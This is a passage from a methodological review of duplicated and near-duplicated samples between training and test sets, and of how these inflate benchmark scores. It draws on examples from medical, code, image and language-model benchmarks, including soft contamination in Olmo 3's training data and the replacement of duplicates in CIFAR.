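Copies are rarely spread evenly over a test set. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), an audit of a benchmark of scanned documents, found that 35.2% of the test images had a duplicate or near-duplicate in the training set. The share was 82% for specifications and 2% for file folders. If specifications are easy to recognise, D will exceed C even without memorisation.

The subsets can differ in other ways too. Huckvale and Moseley (2024), in *A cautionary tale about properly vetting datasets used in supervised learning*, checked a dataset that links chemical compounds to metabolic pathways. Repeated entries averaged 2.76 pathway labels and the others 1.08, so the two subsets are quite different tasks. In the brain tumour data, experts had outlined the tumour in 165 test images, but only 6 of these are in the clean subset.

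*Excess Separability* (2026) warns that the comparison can be circular for language-model test questions, because easy questions tend to be short and formulaic, which also makes them more likely to recur online. Its remedy is to estimate each question's difficulty from models that cannot have seen the test, then compare subsets with the same mix of difficulties.

With class labels, a simpler correction is to reweight the clean accuracy to match the class mix of the duplicated samples. Larson and Leach (2026) did this in *Measuring Duplication, Leakage, and Rendering Dependence in Malware-as-Image Benchmarks* for classifiers that recognise families of malicious software from pictures of the program's bytes. Suppose that the clean accuracy is 0.90 on an easy class and 0.50 on a hard one, and that the clean subset is 20% easy and the duplicated subset 80% easy. Then C is 0.58, but the model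 would have scored 0.82 on the duplicated subset without any copies. If D is 0.95, copies account for 0.13 of the difference and the class mix for the other 0.24. Reweighting only covers classes found in both subsets, and it doesn't correct for differences in difficulty within a class.

Discarding the duplicated samples and reporting C has the same problem. *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data* (2026) simulated this approach with two language models, one of which had test items in its training data. An estimator that uses only clean items can at best recover their average, which is the wrong target if the contaminated items were easier or harder to begin with. The paper's alternative predicts whether the model would have got each contaminated item right without having trained on it. That estimate is also biased, but it accounts for the difference in difficulty.

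### When copies affect other test samples

Copies in training might help with test samples that merely resemble them, which would make C too high. They might also use up the model's capacity, which would make C too low. Larson and Leach found no gain on clean images from extra copies in training, and a loss on three of five datasets.

Retraining a model without the copies also removes training data, which can itself lower the score. In *Do learned image captioning metrics generalize?*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) examined models that learn from human ratings to score image captions. They measured agreement with people by Kendall's τ, a rank correlation, multiplied by 100. After retraining without the copies, one model, Pearl, lost 6.4 points on duplicated test samples. It also lost 1.2 points on samples whose images were not in its training data, and about as much on a benchmark with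 almost no overlap. The researchers subtracted the 1.2 points as a general loss and attributed the remaining 5.2 to the copies.

### Both generalisation gaps

Suppose the model in the first example has an accuracy of 0.99 on its training data and 0.62 on an external test set without copies.

| | Without inflation | As reported |
|---|---|---|
| Internal test accuracy | 0.70 | 0.725 |
| Training-to-test gap | 0.29 | 0.265 |
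| Internal-to-external gap | 0.08 | 0.105 |

The total drop from training to external data is 0.37 in both columns, but copies shift 0.025 of it from the first gap to the second. A team that didn't account for the copies might focus on differences between hospitals' scanners when part of the problem was in its own train/test split.

Copies in the external set instead shrink the reported internal-to-external gap. If 10% of the external samples also have a near-duplicate in training, and the model gets 95% of those right, the external score rises to 0.653. The reported gap is then 0.072, smaller than the true 0.08. At an external overlap of 32%, the reported gap disappears.

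Overlap between collections can be much larger than that. *A Dataset-Centric Benchmark of Deep Learning Methods for Grape Leaf Disease Classification* (2026) found that one public set of grape leaf photographs is entirely contained in another, which explains part of the near-perfect transfer between them. A model trained on the larger set and tested on the smaller has an overlap rate of 100%, so its "external" score is just D. In the caption ratings that Zhang and colleagues audited, the training set of the Spica collection contains 2.2% of Spica's own test samples but 68.4% of the test samples of Polaris, an apparently external collection.

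### A change of ranking

If copies raised every model's score equally, a leaderboard would still list the models in the right order. But some models memorise more than others. With d = 0.10:

| Model | C | D | Reported score S |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.98 | 0.728 |
| B | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.719 |

Model B scores 0.01 higher than model A on clean test samples, but A scores 0.18 higher on samples duplicated from the training set, so A has the higher overall score when the overlap rate exceeds about 5.3%.

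Such differences in memorisation are common. Allamanis tested language models for program code at different sizes and found that larger ones benefited more from copies, so he warns that comparisons on duplicated data can be unfair to smaller models. He recommends including a baseline that only memorises, such as a nearest-neighbour lookup. If it does suspiciously well, the data probably contain copies.

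Zhang and colleagues directly measured how much different learners gain from copies. They divided the training images into five parts and trained five models, each without one part, so that for every duplicated test sample one model had not seen the copy and four had. On the same duplicated samples, having seen the copy raised the score of a simple linear model by 2.1 points and that of a small neural network by 8.4 points. The gain also depended on training time. Pearl's advantage from copies on the duplicated samples grew from 2.5 points after one pass through the data to 10.4 points in later passes, so the ranking of two models could depend on when their developers stopped training.

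### Why AUC does not split this way

Accuracy splits into C and D because it is an average over samples. The Brier score (the average squared error of the predicted probabilities) and log loss are also averages over samples, as Sudjianto and Liu (2025) point out in *Decomposing Global AUC into Cluster-Level Contributions for Localized Model Diagnostics*. AUC is an average over pairs of one positive and one negative case, and the two cases can come from different subsets. Sudjianto and Liu prove that the overall AUC is a weighted sum over every combination of subsets, with each combination weighted by its share of all positive–negative pairs. *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (2022), a study of biased medical labels, gives the four-term version for two groups.

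Suppose that 10% of the positives and 10% of the negatives in a test set have a copy in the training set. Suppose also that the model is confident enough about these memorised cases to rank every pair containing one correctly, and that its AUC on the remaining pairs is 0.80.

| Positive case | Negative case | Share of pairs | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Clean | 81% | 0.80 |
| Clean | Duplicated | 9% | 1.00 |
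| Duplicated | Clean | 9% | 1.00 |
| Duplicated | Duplicated | 1% | 1.00 |

The overall AUC is 0.838. Applying d(D − C) to the AUCs of the two subsets would predict an inflation of 0.02, but the actual inflation is 0.038 because 19% of the pairs include a duplicated case. The formula cannot be used if all the copies are in one class, as with the reused healthy controls in the muscular dystrophy study. The duplicated subset then has no positives, and therefore no AUC of its own, and the whole effect comes from pairs of one duplicated and one non-duplicated case.

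### Copies within the test set

Copies that are all in the test set don't leak answers, but they make a score look more precise than it is. The usual 95% confidence interval for an accuracy of 0.725 on 1,000 independent samples is about ±2.8 percentage points. If the test set consists of 250 specimens with four near-identical records each, and the model treats all four alike, there are only 250 independent results, and the interval should be about ±5.5 points.

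*Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) gives the general correction for clusters of test items with correlated results, and identifies near-duplicates as one cause of them. For clusters of average size m, the number of test items needed grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1) × ICC, where ICC is the correlation between results within a cluster. With m = 4 and an ICC of 0.5, a benchmark needs 2.5 times as many items, or its confidence interval will be about 58% wider.

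Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, computes the standard error from the clusters. On DROP, a reading test that asks many questions about each passage, the clustered standard error was three times the naive one. Zhang and colleagues handled the same problem by resampling whole images, each with all of its ratings.

Repeats in the test set also change what the average measures, because a specimen with four records counts four times. Allamanis suggests weighting each record by one divided by its number of copies.

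### Are repeats part of the real task?

These calculations treat the score on unrepeated data as the correct one. If the model will also receive near-duplicates of its training data in use, a score computed without them could be too low. Kapoor and Narayanan's definition of leakage allows for this, because it covers only relationships that would be absent from new data of the kind the claim is about.

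Allamanis applies the same test to program code, asking what data the finished tool will work on. A code-completion tool predicts the next word as a programmer types. Programmers paste duplicate code in whole blocks instead of typing it out, so the tool is almost never used on copies, and the relevant score is the one without them. Duplicates do belong in the data for some uses of JsNice, a tool that guesses the original variable names in JavaScript that has been deliberately made hard to read. Its developers told Allamanis that users often submit files with common libraries bundled in, in many versions. He agrees that the training and test data should include duplicates when the goal is to match such files to known code. JsNice got 55% of names right when the test files included copies of training files and 34% when they didn't.

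The accuracy a user sees is (1 − u)C + uD, where u is the share of that user's cases that have a near-duplicate in the training data. The reported score matches this accuracy only if u equals d. With C = 0.70 and D = 0.95, a user with u = 0.30 would see 0.775, so the reported 0.725 would be too low. The ranking of models can also change with u, and Model A is the better choice for anyone whose u is above 5.3%.

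However, d need not equal u, because it depends on how the data was collected and split. In one collection of Java code, Allamanis expected 24.1% of test files to have a copy in training under a random split, but only 8.9% under a split by project. The second figure is the better guide for a tool that will be used on new projects.

Splitting by date gives a more direct estimate of u. Larson and Leach trained on malware that had appeared by January 2020 and tested on samples from the following sixteen months. Only 2.3% of the test images had a near-duplicate in training, compared with 17–18% in random splits of the same size. Identical files had already been removed from the collection, so a virus scanner in daily use may encounter a higher share of repeats than 2.3%.

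In medicine the objection seldom holds for true copies. A laboratory deposits a tumour measurement twice because it reuses its data, and no future patient will arrive with a measurement that is already in the training set. Saeb and colleagues do accept training on a patient's own records if the goal is to predict that patient's future condition and the split is by time. For diagnosing new patients, they illustrate the error of a random split with four imaginary people, two healthy ones who walk at 1.0 and 0.4 metres per second and two with Parkinson's disease who walk at 0.6 and 0.2. With ten records per person, a random split gives 100% accuracy because each speed identifies one person. Holding out whole people gives about 50%, no better than guessing.

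## Experiments that put duplicates in on purpose

Screening a benchmark can find copies, but it can't show how much they raise the score, because the duplicated test samples may be easier than the rest. To separate the two effects, a researcher can vary how many test samples have a near-duplicate in training, keep the model and the rest of the data fixed, and measure the score each time. If the score rises with the number of shared pairs, the copies caused the rise.

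It is hard to change only the overlap between training and test sets. Adding a copy makes the training set bigger, and moving one member of a pair across the split changes both sets. The researcher also chooses the overlap rate. A large effect at 50% overlap is good evidence that copies can inflate a score, but real benchmarks may have far fewer of them.

### The Doppelgänger Inflation Test

A group at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore has built a standard version of this experiment for biomedical data. *How doppelgänger effects in biomedical data confound machine learning* (2022) introduced the group's term "data doppelgängers" for independently derived samples that are very similar to each other. They need not be copies. Kabir, Wang and Goh (2025), in *Exploiting the similarity of dissimilarities for biomedical applications and enhanced machine learning*, call the experiment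 the Doppelgänger Inflation Test. With the group's software function, *verifyDoppelgangers*, it works as follows:

1. Find the doppelgänger pairs, which are pairs of samples with the same label that are more alike than any case and any control.
2. Draw up several divisions of the data into a training set and a validation set, which serves as the test set here. The first division has no pair with a member on each side, and each later one has more such pairs.
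3. For each division, train twelve nearest-neighbour classifiers. Ten use randomly chosen features, one uses the features that vary most between samples, and one uses those that vary least.
4. Compare the validation accuracies. If the accuracy of the ten random-feature models rises with the number of shared pairs, the pairs are "functional doppelgängers", meaning that they inflate scores.

Using random features makes it harder for the model to score well without recognising duplicates. If an analyst picks 20 genes because they differ between patients and controls, a good score could come from the biology. Twenty random genes usually carry much less information about the disease, but they are enough to recognise a near-copy, since two near-copies agree on almost every gene. Some diseases alter thousands of genes, so even random genes can be informative. The test is therefore based on a rise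 in accuracy, and the first score doesn't have to be at chance.

Wang, Choy and Goh (2022), in *Doppelgänger spotting in biomedical gene expression data*, suggest using the scores of the random-feature models as a baseline for judging other models. If a model trained on carefully selected genes scores no better than one trained on random genes, the selection has probably not improved the model.

A weakness of the test is that step 1 partly guarantees the result. If a validation sample has its partner in the training set, no training sample with the wrong label can be as similar to it. A model that used all the features and copied the label of the most correlated training sample would get every such sample right. Using random subsets of features weakens this guarantee but doesn't remove it. The test therefore can't distinguish copies from patients who are typical cases of the same disease.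 Kabir and colleagues partly accept this point and advise researchers to ask first whether their data represent the population and whether such high similarity is expected there.

### Gut bacteria and three diseases

*Detecting and mitigating doppelgänger bias in microbiome data* (2025) applied this design to stool samples, each described by the amounts of different bacteria in it. The paper used nearest-neighbour classifiers to recognise colorectal cancer, inflammatory bowel disease, or infection with *Clostridioides difficile*, a bacterium that causes severe diarrhoea. With k = 5, these classifiers give a new sample the most common label among the five most similar training samples.

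In the baseline run, all doppelgänger samples were in the training set. Later runs shared more and more pairs between the training and validation sets. There were two controls:

- The negative control simulated guessing, with a 50% chance of being right on each validation sample.
- The positive control was a validation set with as many duplicates of training samples as the data allowed.

Accuracy rose for all three diseases, and the paper gives the rises as rounded averages. The last column below is our own estimate of the validation set's overlap rate, assuming the model got every duplicated sample right and did no better than before on the others.

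| Disease | Accuracy with no shared pairs | Accuracy with shared pairs | Smallest overlap rate that could explain the rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorectal cancer | 30% | 50% | 29% |
| *C. difficile* infection | 40% | 70% | 50% |
| Inflammatory bowel disease | 85% | 95% | 67% |

These doses are very high. According to the paper's abstract, doppelgängers that make up only 1–10% of samples can raise accuracy by 15–30 percentage points, but that is true only if the analyst gathers them in a small validation set. The *C. difficile* data have 16 pairs among 337 samples. If no sample belongs to two pairs, a random 80:20 split would give an overlap rate of about 8%, and copies could raise an accuracy of 40% by at most 5 points.

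The colorectal cancer result is also odd because a model with 30% accuracy does worse than the simulated guesser, and at its best the model only matched it. The most likely reason is a small validation set. The cancer dataset in which the screen found doppelgängers has 60 samples and four pairs, and four pairs can make up 29% of a validation set only if it has about 14 samples. Each sample then changes accuracy by about 7 points.

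The validation samples also changed between runs. The baseline used only ordinary samples, while later runs included doppelgänger samples, which may be easier to classify even without a partner in training. In the *C. difficile* data, the doppelgänger samples had fewer kinds of bacteria than the others and a significantly different mix of species. A cleaner experiment would keep the same validation samples in every run and change only whether their partners are in the training set.

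#### Why nearest-neighbour models are an extreme case

A nearest-neighbour model stores its whole training set and predicts from the few most similar samples, so a training copy of a test sample directly affects the prediction for that sample. Most other models fit a limited number of parameters to all the training samples at once, so a single copy is only one of many influences on the prediction.

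Even here, the effect depends on k. Suppose that each ordinary neighbour has the right label half the time, independently of the others. A model with k = 1 goes from 50% to 100% accuracy on a sample whose copy is in the training set. With k = 5, the copy has one vote in five, and accuracy rises only to 69%. By the same calculation, a model that starts at 40% would reach about 60% even if every validation sample had one copy in training. The *C. difficile* models reached 70%, so the samples probably had several close relatives each or were easier to classify.

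The researchers repeated the experiment with support vector machines and random forests, which don't simply look up neighbours, and found the same upward trend. F1 scores and AUC rose as well. The main text gives no separate accuracies for these models, so it is unclear whether they gained less, or by how much.

### Brain scans entered twice

Rosenblatt, Tejavibulya and colleagues (2024), in *Data leakage inflates prediction performance in connectome-based machine learning models*, added exact copies to carefully checked data. They used four brain-scan datasets of young people, each with about 400 to 8,000 participants. Each connectome was a table of how strongly activity in each pair of 268 brain regions rose and fell together. The models used it to predict a person's age, score on a matrix reasoning test and level of attention problems.

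The researchers picked a random 5%, 10% or 20% of participants and entered them a second time as if they were new people. They then ran five-fold cross-validation 100 times on the enlarged data and compared the scores with those from the original data. The overlap rates are higher than the percentages of participants repeated, at roughly 8%, 15% and 27%. For example, repeating 20% of a 1,000-person dataset gives 1,200 records, of which 400 have a copy, and random folds separate about 80% of the pairs.

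Scores rose at all three doses. In the Human Connectome Project's development study, the highest dose had this effect on r, the correlation between predicted and true values:

| Predicted quantity | r without copies | r with 20% of participants repeated |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Matrix reasoning | 0.30 | 0.44 |
| Attention problems | 0.01 | 0.29 |

Duplicates raised the weakest model's score the most. Without them, it could not predict attention problems from the connectome. With them, it scored about as well as the matrix reasoning model did without duplicates, which would pass for an ordinary publishable result in this field. Rosenblatt and colleagues suggest that a model relies on leaked information when there is no strong real relationship to learn. Another, simpler reason is that a model with a correlation of 0.80 has little room to improve.

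The type of model mattered too. Across the four collections, the 20% dose raised r by these amounts:

- 0.06 to 0.45 for support vector regression with a radial kernel, which predicts from a new scan's distance to the training scans
- 0.04 to 0.29 for ridge regression, a linear model
- 0.00 to 0.17 for connectome-based predictive modelling, which reduces each scan to one number and fits a straight line

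This order is expected if the copies affect scores through memorisation, since a linear model can hardly memorise individual people. Rosenblatt and colleagues did not test neural networks but expect them to be more vulnerable.

An experiment with real twins shows that a record must be much closer than a relative's to have this effect. The researchers took 563 pairs of twins from one collection and split them at random, ignoring family. About 80% of test participants then had a twin in training, three times the overlap rate in the 20% experiment. Compared with a split that kept families together, r rose by only 0.04 for age and 0.02 for the other two measures. Twins share an age, so the model could have predicted age correctly by recognising the sibling. A second scan of the same person would fall somewhere between a twin and an exact copy, but the study did not measure its effect.

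Duplicates had less predictable effects in small samples. With 400 participants from the largest collection, repeating 20% of them raised r for matrix reasoning by 0.17 to 0.43, depending on the sample and the random split. A single split of a small dataset could therefore produce modest or huge inflation.

### Duplicated source code

Allamanis ran the best-known early experiments on code in 2018. He used the duplicates already in public collections instead of planting copies, and controlled which of them stayed. He trained each model on data with duplicates and scored it on two test sets, one that included files duplicated in training and one that didn't. He also trained the same model after removing all duplicates, which provides C₀, the accuracy on clean samples when the training data have no copies.

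The main case was a small neural network that predicts the next token, such as a word or symbol, in JavaScript files. The results are averages over five random splits:

| Measure | Test set with copies of training files | Clean test set | Clean test set, duplicates also removed from training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, all tokens | 55.1% | 49.1% | 49.2% |
| Accuracy, identifiers only | 17.7% | 8.6% | 8.3% |

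Identifiers, the names programmers give to variables and functions, are rare and hard to guess, and copies doubled the model's score on them. With this kind of split, about 24% of test files in this collection have a near-duplicate in the training set. If those files are of average length, the model must have predicted about 46% of identifiers correctly in duplicated files, against 9% in the rest.

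Memorisation may not explain all of that difference. Many of the near-duplicates in this collection are configuration files that differ only in their settings, and these may be easy to predict even without a copy in the training set. The experiment can't separate the two effects, because the test set with copies contains different files from the clean one.

Removing the duplicated files from the test set lowered the F1 of code2vec, which names methods from their code, from 51.0 to 44.7. PHOG, a code-completion model, dropped from 75.7% to 71.8% on types but from 43.9% to 25.6% on text strings. As in the brain-scan results, the losses were largest where the score without duplicates was lowest.

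If copies help only on the test items they duplicate, clean scores should be about the same with or without duplicates in training. The small network's results support this assumption, since its accuracy on clean files was 49.1% with duplicates in training and 49.2% without. PHOG and code2vec did slightly worse on most measures when the training data included duplicates. JsNice, which restores variable names, did better with them, scoring 34.4% on clean files compared with 29.4% without. Allamanis attributes this to the smaller training set left after deduplication.

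Both sets of experiments are now dated. Allamanis's network represented each token by 128 numbers, and the connectome models were simpler still. From 2022 onward, researchers turned to the training data of large language models, looking first for word-for-word copies of test questions and then, from about 2023, for rewritten versions. Developers also began to filter their training data, mostly by searching for long runs of words shared with a benchmark. Those filters catch the kind of duplicate that Allamanis studied but miss most rewritten questions.

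### Rewritten test questions in language-model training data

*Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) calls training on semantic duplicates of test items soft contamination. Its definition of a semantic duplicate is broad. A training item counts if learning to solve it is enough to solve the test item, so a harder problem that contains the test problem counts as well. The researchers searched the training data of Olmo 3, a language model whose developers publish their data, in four steps:

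1. Embed all of the data used to fine-tune the model and a random 1% of the data used to pretrain it, about 260 gigabytes of text in total.
2. Compute the cosine of each benchmark item with every piece of text, and keep the top 0.1% in each of five datasets.
3. Take 100 of these matches per item and dataset, either the closest or a random selection, and have a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, judge whether each is a semantic duplicate.
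4. Have a stronger model, Gemini 3 Pro, check the pairs that the first one accepted.

On 190 pairs that the researchers labelled by hand, the first judge accepted as duplicates at least 96% of the pairs that stated the same task and at most 5.5% of the non-duplicates. It missed up to 30% of the pairs in which the training problem contained the test problem.

They found semantic duplicates of every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and of 76% of the problems in a test set from Codeforces, a programming competition site. They call these figures lower bounds, because the judge missed some duplicates and was given only the closest matches. But false acceptances inflate the figures. If the two judges together wrongly accepted just 1 in 100 non-duplicates, an item with 500 candidates would almost certainly get at least one false match. Counting only the single closest match reduces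 this problem, and gives about 90% for MBPP and 28% for Codeforces.

Ordinary filters would have removed few of the pairs. The researchers reproduced several developers' published filters, and the best removed 6.5% of the Codeforces pairs. All the methods combined removed 11% of the Codeforces pairs and 0.6% of the MBPP pairs.

#### The calibration curve

The judge's verdicts also show how likely a pair is to be a duplicate at each level of similarity. The curve rests on 128,408 pairs, which the researchers sorted by cosine into 30 bands:

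| Cosine similarity | Share of pairs that are duplicates |
|---|---|
| Below about 0.35 | Under 1% |
| 0.4 to 0.7 | Rises steeply |
| Above 0.8 | 60–85% |

They suggest a cut-off between 0.5 and 0.6, where the curve is steepest. Even among pairs with a similarity above 0.8, 15% to 40% were not duplicates, so the flagged pairs would still need a judge. The curve is also specific to programming problems and to one embedding model, llama-embed-nemotron-8B. For MuSR, a set of murder mysteries in which the model must pick the culprit from two suspects, the highest cosine similarity was about 0.4, and manual checks found no duplicates.

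This kind of curve is more useful than a single threshold because it shows how many false matches to expect at any cut-off. But producing it takes a lot of labelling, and the labels here come from another language model.

#### Training on half of a benchmark

To measure the effect on scores, the researchers split each benchmark in half. They fine-tuned Olmo 3 on duplicates of one half, the seen items, and tested it on the originals of both halves. The duplicates were exact copies in some runs, while other runs used semantic duplicates made for the experiment, such as a murder mystery with a new story around the same chain of clues. Claude Opus 4.5, a stronger model, wrote the worked solutions used for fine-tuning. ZebraLogic, the third benchmark, consists of logic-grid puzzles.

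| Benchmark | Accuracy before | Exact copies, seen | Exact copies, unseen | Semantic duplicates, seen | Semantic duplicates, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | 66.0% | 87.9% | 87.3% | 85.7–87.5% | 86.0–87.9% |
| ZebraLogic | 36.9% | 48.4% | 43.4% | 28.0–39.2% | 28.4–36.8% |
| MBPP | 46.4% | 63.0% | 48.8% | 55.1% | 53.6% |

On MuSR, the model improved by about 20 points on mysteries whether or not its training data contained duplicates of them. On MBPP, exact copies improved scores almost only on the seen items, while semantic duplicates improved scores on both seen and unseen items. The ZebraLogic results are hard to use because Olmo 3's training data already contained exact copies of at least 49.5% of the puzzles, so many "unseen" items were not new to the model.

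#### A lower dose

Fine-tuning on nothing but duplicates is an unrealistic dose, so the researchers ran a second experiment. They started from three base models and gave each 10,000 ordinary training examples. In two of the three versions, they replaced 500 of these examples with four duplicates of each of 125 MuSR items. Accuracy after ten passes through the data was:

| Model | What replaced the 500 examples | Seen items | Unseen items |
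|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | Nothing | 52.5% | 51.0% |
| | Semantic duplicates | 69.4% | 62.4% |
| | Exact copies | 75.5% | 51.2% |
| Qwen3 8B | Nothing | 60.4% | 59.0% |
| | Semantic duplicates | 73.6% | 68.9% |
| | Exact copies | 99.2% | 65.6% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | Nothing | 62.3% | 63.3% |
| | Semantic duplicates | 77.6% | 74.7% |
| | Exact copies | 100.0% | 75.0% |

Semantic duplicates raised accuracy on the unseen items by 10 to 11 points in all three models. The evidence is weakest for Olmo 3. Halfway through training, its contaminated and clean versions did equally well on unseen items, and part of the final gap arose because the clean version got worse.

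The researchers describe four duplicates per 10,000 examples as a natural rate, based on MBPP, where 40% of the top 0.1% of matches were duplicates. This rate is probably too high. The study's appendix gives tens to a hundred duplicates for MBPP, apparently per problem, among some 350 million texts, which is more than a thousand times rarer. That count is too low because it covers only pairs the judge saw, but the gap is very wide. MBPP is also full of common elementary tasks, such as flattening a list, whereas the search found no natural duplicates of MuSR.

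### Gains on test items without duplicates

The estimate d(D − C) from the previous section assumes that copies help only the test items they duplicate. We can check the estimate against these results by treating the two halves of MuSR as one test set with a 50% overlap rate.

| Model and duplicates | Actual rise over the clean version | Rise estimated by d(D − C) |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3, exact copies | 12 points | 12 points |
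| Qwen3.5, exact copies | 25 points | 13 points |
| Olmo 3, semantic duplicates | 14 points | 4 points |
| Qwen3.5, semantic duplicates | 13 points | 1 point |

The estimate is right for exact copies in Olmo 3, because the model memorised the seen items and learned nothing else from them. It misses half of the rise for exact copies in Qwen3.5 and most of the rise for semantic duplicates. An auditor who compared the contaminated Qwen3.5's accuracy on the two halves would find 77.6% and 74.7% and conclude that the duplicates had little effect.

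It is harder to tell whether the gain on unseen items is inflation or learning. The researchers call it shallow generalisation, meaning improvement on one benchmark that does not carry over to related ones. They cite the flat scores on True Detective, another set of mysteries, after the first experiment. But Olmo 3 scored 28% there, and guessing gives about 24%, so the test was too hard to reveal a moderate improvement. The gain on MBPP did carry over to HumanEval, a different set of Python problems. Semantic duplicates raised the HumanEval score from 55.3% to 67.0%, which suggests that the model had become better at writing short programs.

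They also argue that the gain requires duplicates, because fine-tuning on the most similar non-duplicates in the training data had almost no effect on MuSR scores. That comparison is weak because the most similar texts had a cosine similarity of only about 0.4 and were not murder mysteries. The experiment lacked a control in which the model was fine-tuned on new mysteries produced by the same method but not based on any test item. If that raised the unseen score just as much, the gain would come from learning how such puzzles work from 500 worked examples. Base Olmo 3 scored 50% when choosing between two suspects, which is no better than guessing, so it had a lot to learn about the format alone.

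For small models trained from scratch, such as Allamanis's network, the score on the clean subset seems to be a fair estimate of the score the model would get if trained without duplicates. For pretrained language models it can be several points too high, and the only sure way to find out is to retrain the model without the duplicates.

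## Removing or replacing duplicates in existing benchmarks

An analyst who finds duplicates in an existing benchmark can't choose how many there are. The remaining option is to compare scores with and without them, which researchers have done in four ways:

| Comparison | Training runs | What changes besides the copies |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicated subset against clean subset | One | The test items, which may be easier or harder in one subset |
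| Full test set against the test set without duplicates | One | The mix of items in the test set |
| Original test set against a version with new samples in place of the duplicates | One | The new samples may be harder or easier than the old ones |
| Model trained on all the data against a model trained without the copies | At least two | The amount and kind of training data, and chance differences between runs |

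For accuracy, scoring the duplicate and clean subsets separately uses the same predictions as deleting the duplicates and gives the same information on a different scale. Deletion lowers the score by d(D − C), where d is the fraction of test samples that are duplicates, and D and C are the accuracies on the duplicate and clean subsets. If 5% of the test samples are duplicates and the gap between the subsets is 20 points, deletion lowers the score by only one point. Two papers could therefore correctly describe the same model's inflation as large or small, depending on which measure they use.

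Neither the score on the full test set nor the score after removing duplicates measures how the model would have done on the duplicated items without their copies in the training set. The gap between the two scores overstates the inflation if those items are easy anyway, and it can disappear or change sign if they are hard. Retraining without the copies avoids this problem because the test items stay the same and only the training data changes, but it requires the original training setup and removes data that may have been useful.

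### CIFAR: new images in place of the duplicates

CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 were standard tests of image recognition in the 2010s. Each has 50,000 training and 10,000 test photographs of 32 × 32 pixels, in 10 or 100 classes. In 2019, Barz and Denzler found that 3.3% of CIFAR-10 test images and 10% of CIFAR-100 test images have duplicates in the training or test set. Excluding the 39 and 104 repeats within the test sets, 2.9% and 8.9% of test images have duplicates in the training data. Another group had earlier estimated the CIFAR-10 share at 8%.

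Barz and Denzler replaced every duplicate with a new picture from Tiny Images, the web collection from which CIFAR came. An annotator looked at each candidate beside its three nearest neighbours in the existing data and rejected it if it duplicated any of them. They then trained six networks on the unchanged training data and scored each one on the old and new test sets. These are the results for CIFAR-100, with the last column worked out from the others:

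| Network | Error, old test set | Error, new test set | Rise in points | Rise relative to old error | Fall relative to old accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain-11 | 27.82% | 31.34% | 3.52 | 12.7% | 4.9% |
| ResNet-110 | 26.05% | 29.24% | 3.19 | 12.2% | 4.3% |
| WRN-28-10 | 18.95% | 21.48% | 2.53 | 13.4% | 3.1% |
| DenseNet-BC | 18.62% | 21.02% | 2.40 | 12.9% | 2.9% |
| ResNeXt-29 | 18.38% | 20.84% | 2.46 | 13.4% | 3.0% |
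| PyramidNet | 17.05% | 19.38% | 2.33 | 13.7% | 2.8% |

The paper's abstract reports a drop in accuracy of "between 9% and 14%" relative to the original performance, but the table shows that these percentages are the rise in error divided by the original error. Accuracy fell by 0.30 to 0.52 points on CIFAR-10 and by 2.33 to 3.52 points on CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-10, where the best network got 96% of the images right, a 9% relative drop in accuracy would be more than 8 points, but replacing 3.3% of the images can lower accuracy by at most 3.3 points. The lower end of the reported range is also slightly off, because the smallest relative rise in error, for DenseNet on CIFAR-10, is 7.7%.

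Part of even this smaller drop is unrelated to duplicates, because the new images were harder than the rest of the test set. ResNet-110 made 526 errors on the old CIFAR-10 test set, none of them on the 286 images with a duplicate in training, and 577 on the new one. The 325 new images must therefore account for at least 51 errors, an error rate of about 16% or more, compared with 5.4% on old images without a training duplicate. The same calculation for CIFAR-100 gives at least 35% on the new images and 28% on the old ones.

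Deleting the test images that had a training duplicate would have raised ResNet-110's error by about 0.16 points on CIFAR-10 and 2.3 points on CIFAR-100. Barz and Denzler replaced those images instead, which raised the error by 0.51 and 3.19 points. It isn't clear why the new images were harder. The new annotator may have accepted less typical images than the original labellers did. The labelling instructions for CIFAR-100 were never public, so Barz and Denzler had to infer them from the data.

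The ranking of the networks stayed the same on CIFAR-100, and on CIFAR-10 only WRN and DenseNet, which had been 0.01 points apart, swapped places. Barz and Denzler point out that all six networks were large enough to memorise the whole training set. The duplicates could still have disadvantaged smaller networks that generalise just as well, but the comparison didn't include any such networks.

### Fashion-MNIST: deleting the look-alikes

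Geier (2019), in *Training on Test Data*, screened Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grey pictures of clothes from an online shop. An analyst went through the closest pairs and deleted 5.98% of the 10,000 test images as very similar to a training image. The accuracy of four simple classifiers fell by less than one point:

| Classifier | Full test set | After deletion | Implied accuracy on deleted images |
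|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model (SGD) | 82.9% | 82.0% | 97% |
| Perceptron | 75.9% | 75.4% | 84% |
| Decision tree | 78.9% | 78.3% | 88% |
| Random forest | 84.4% | 84.0% | 91% |

The last column is calculated from the other two and could be off by about two points because of rounding. All four classifiers did better on the deleted images than on the rest, which would usually be taken as a sign of memorisation, but the gap was largest for the linear model and smallest for the random forest. If copies were responsible, the order should be reversed, because a random forest can memorise individual training images and a linear model mostly can't.

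A more likely explanation is that the deleted images were easy to classify. Geier's criteria counted two images as very similar if their outlines matched and they differed in at most one feature, such as buttons or a pattern. Two different plain T-shirts could meet these criteria, and plain T-shirts are easy to classify. Geier warns that deletion changes the mix of test images, but considers this acceptable for a benchmark that nobody uses to predict performance in a real shop.

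### Buildings and eardrums: large gaps

*Data Leakage Detection and De-duplication in Large Scale Geospatial Image Datasets*, presented at the CVPR computer vision conference in 2026, found a much larger effect in the AICrowd Mapping Challenge, a benchmark for tracing buildings in overhead images. The paper scored the HiSup model, using its published weights, separately on test images with an exact copy in the training set (seen) and on those without one (unseen).

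| Test images | AP | AP50 | AP75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 79.4 | 92.7 | 85.3 |
| Seen | 79.7 | 92.7 | 85.4 |
| Unseen | 65.4 | 87.1 | 74.5 |

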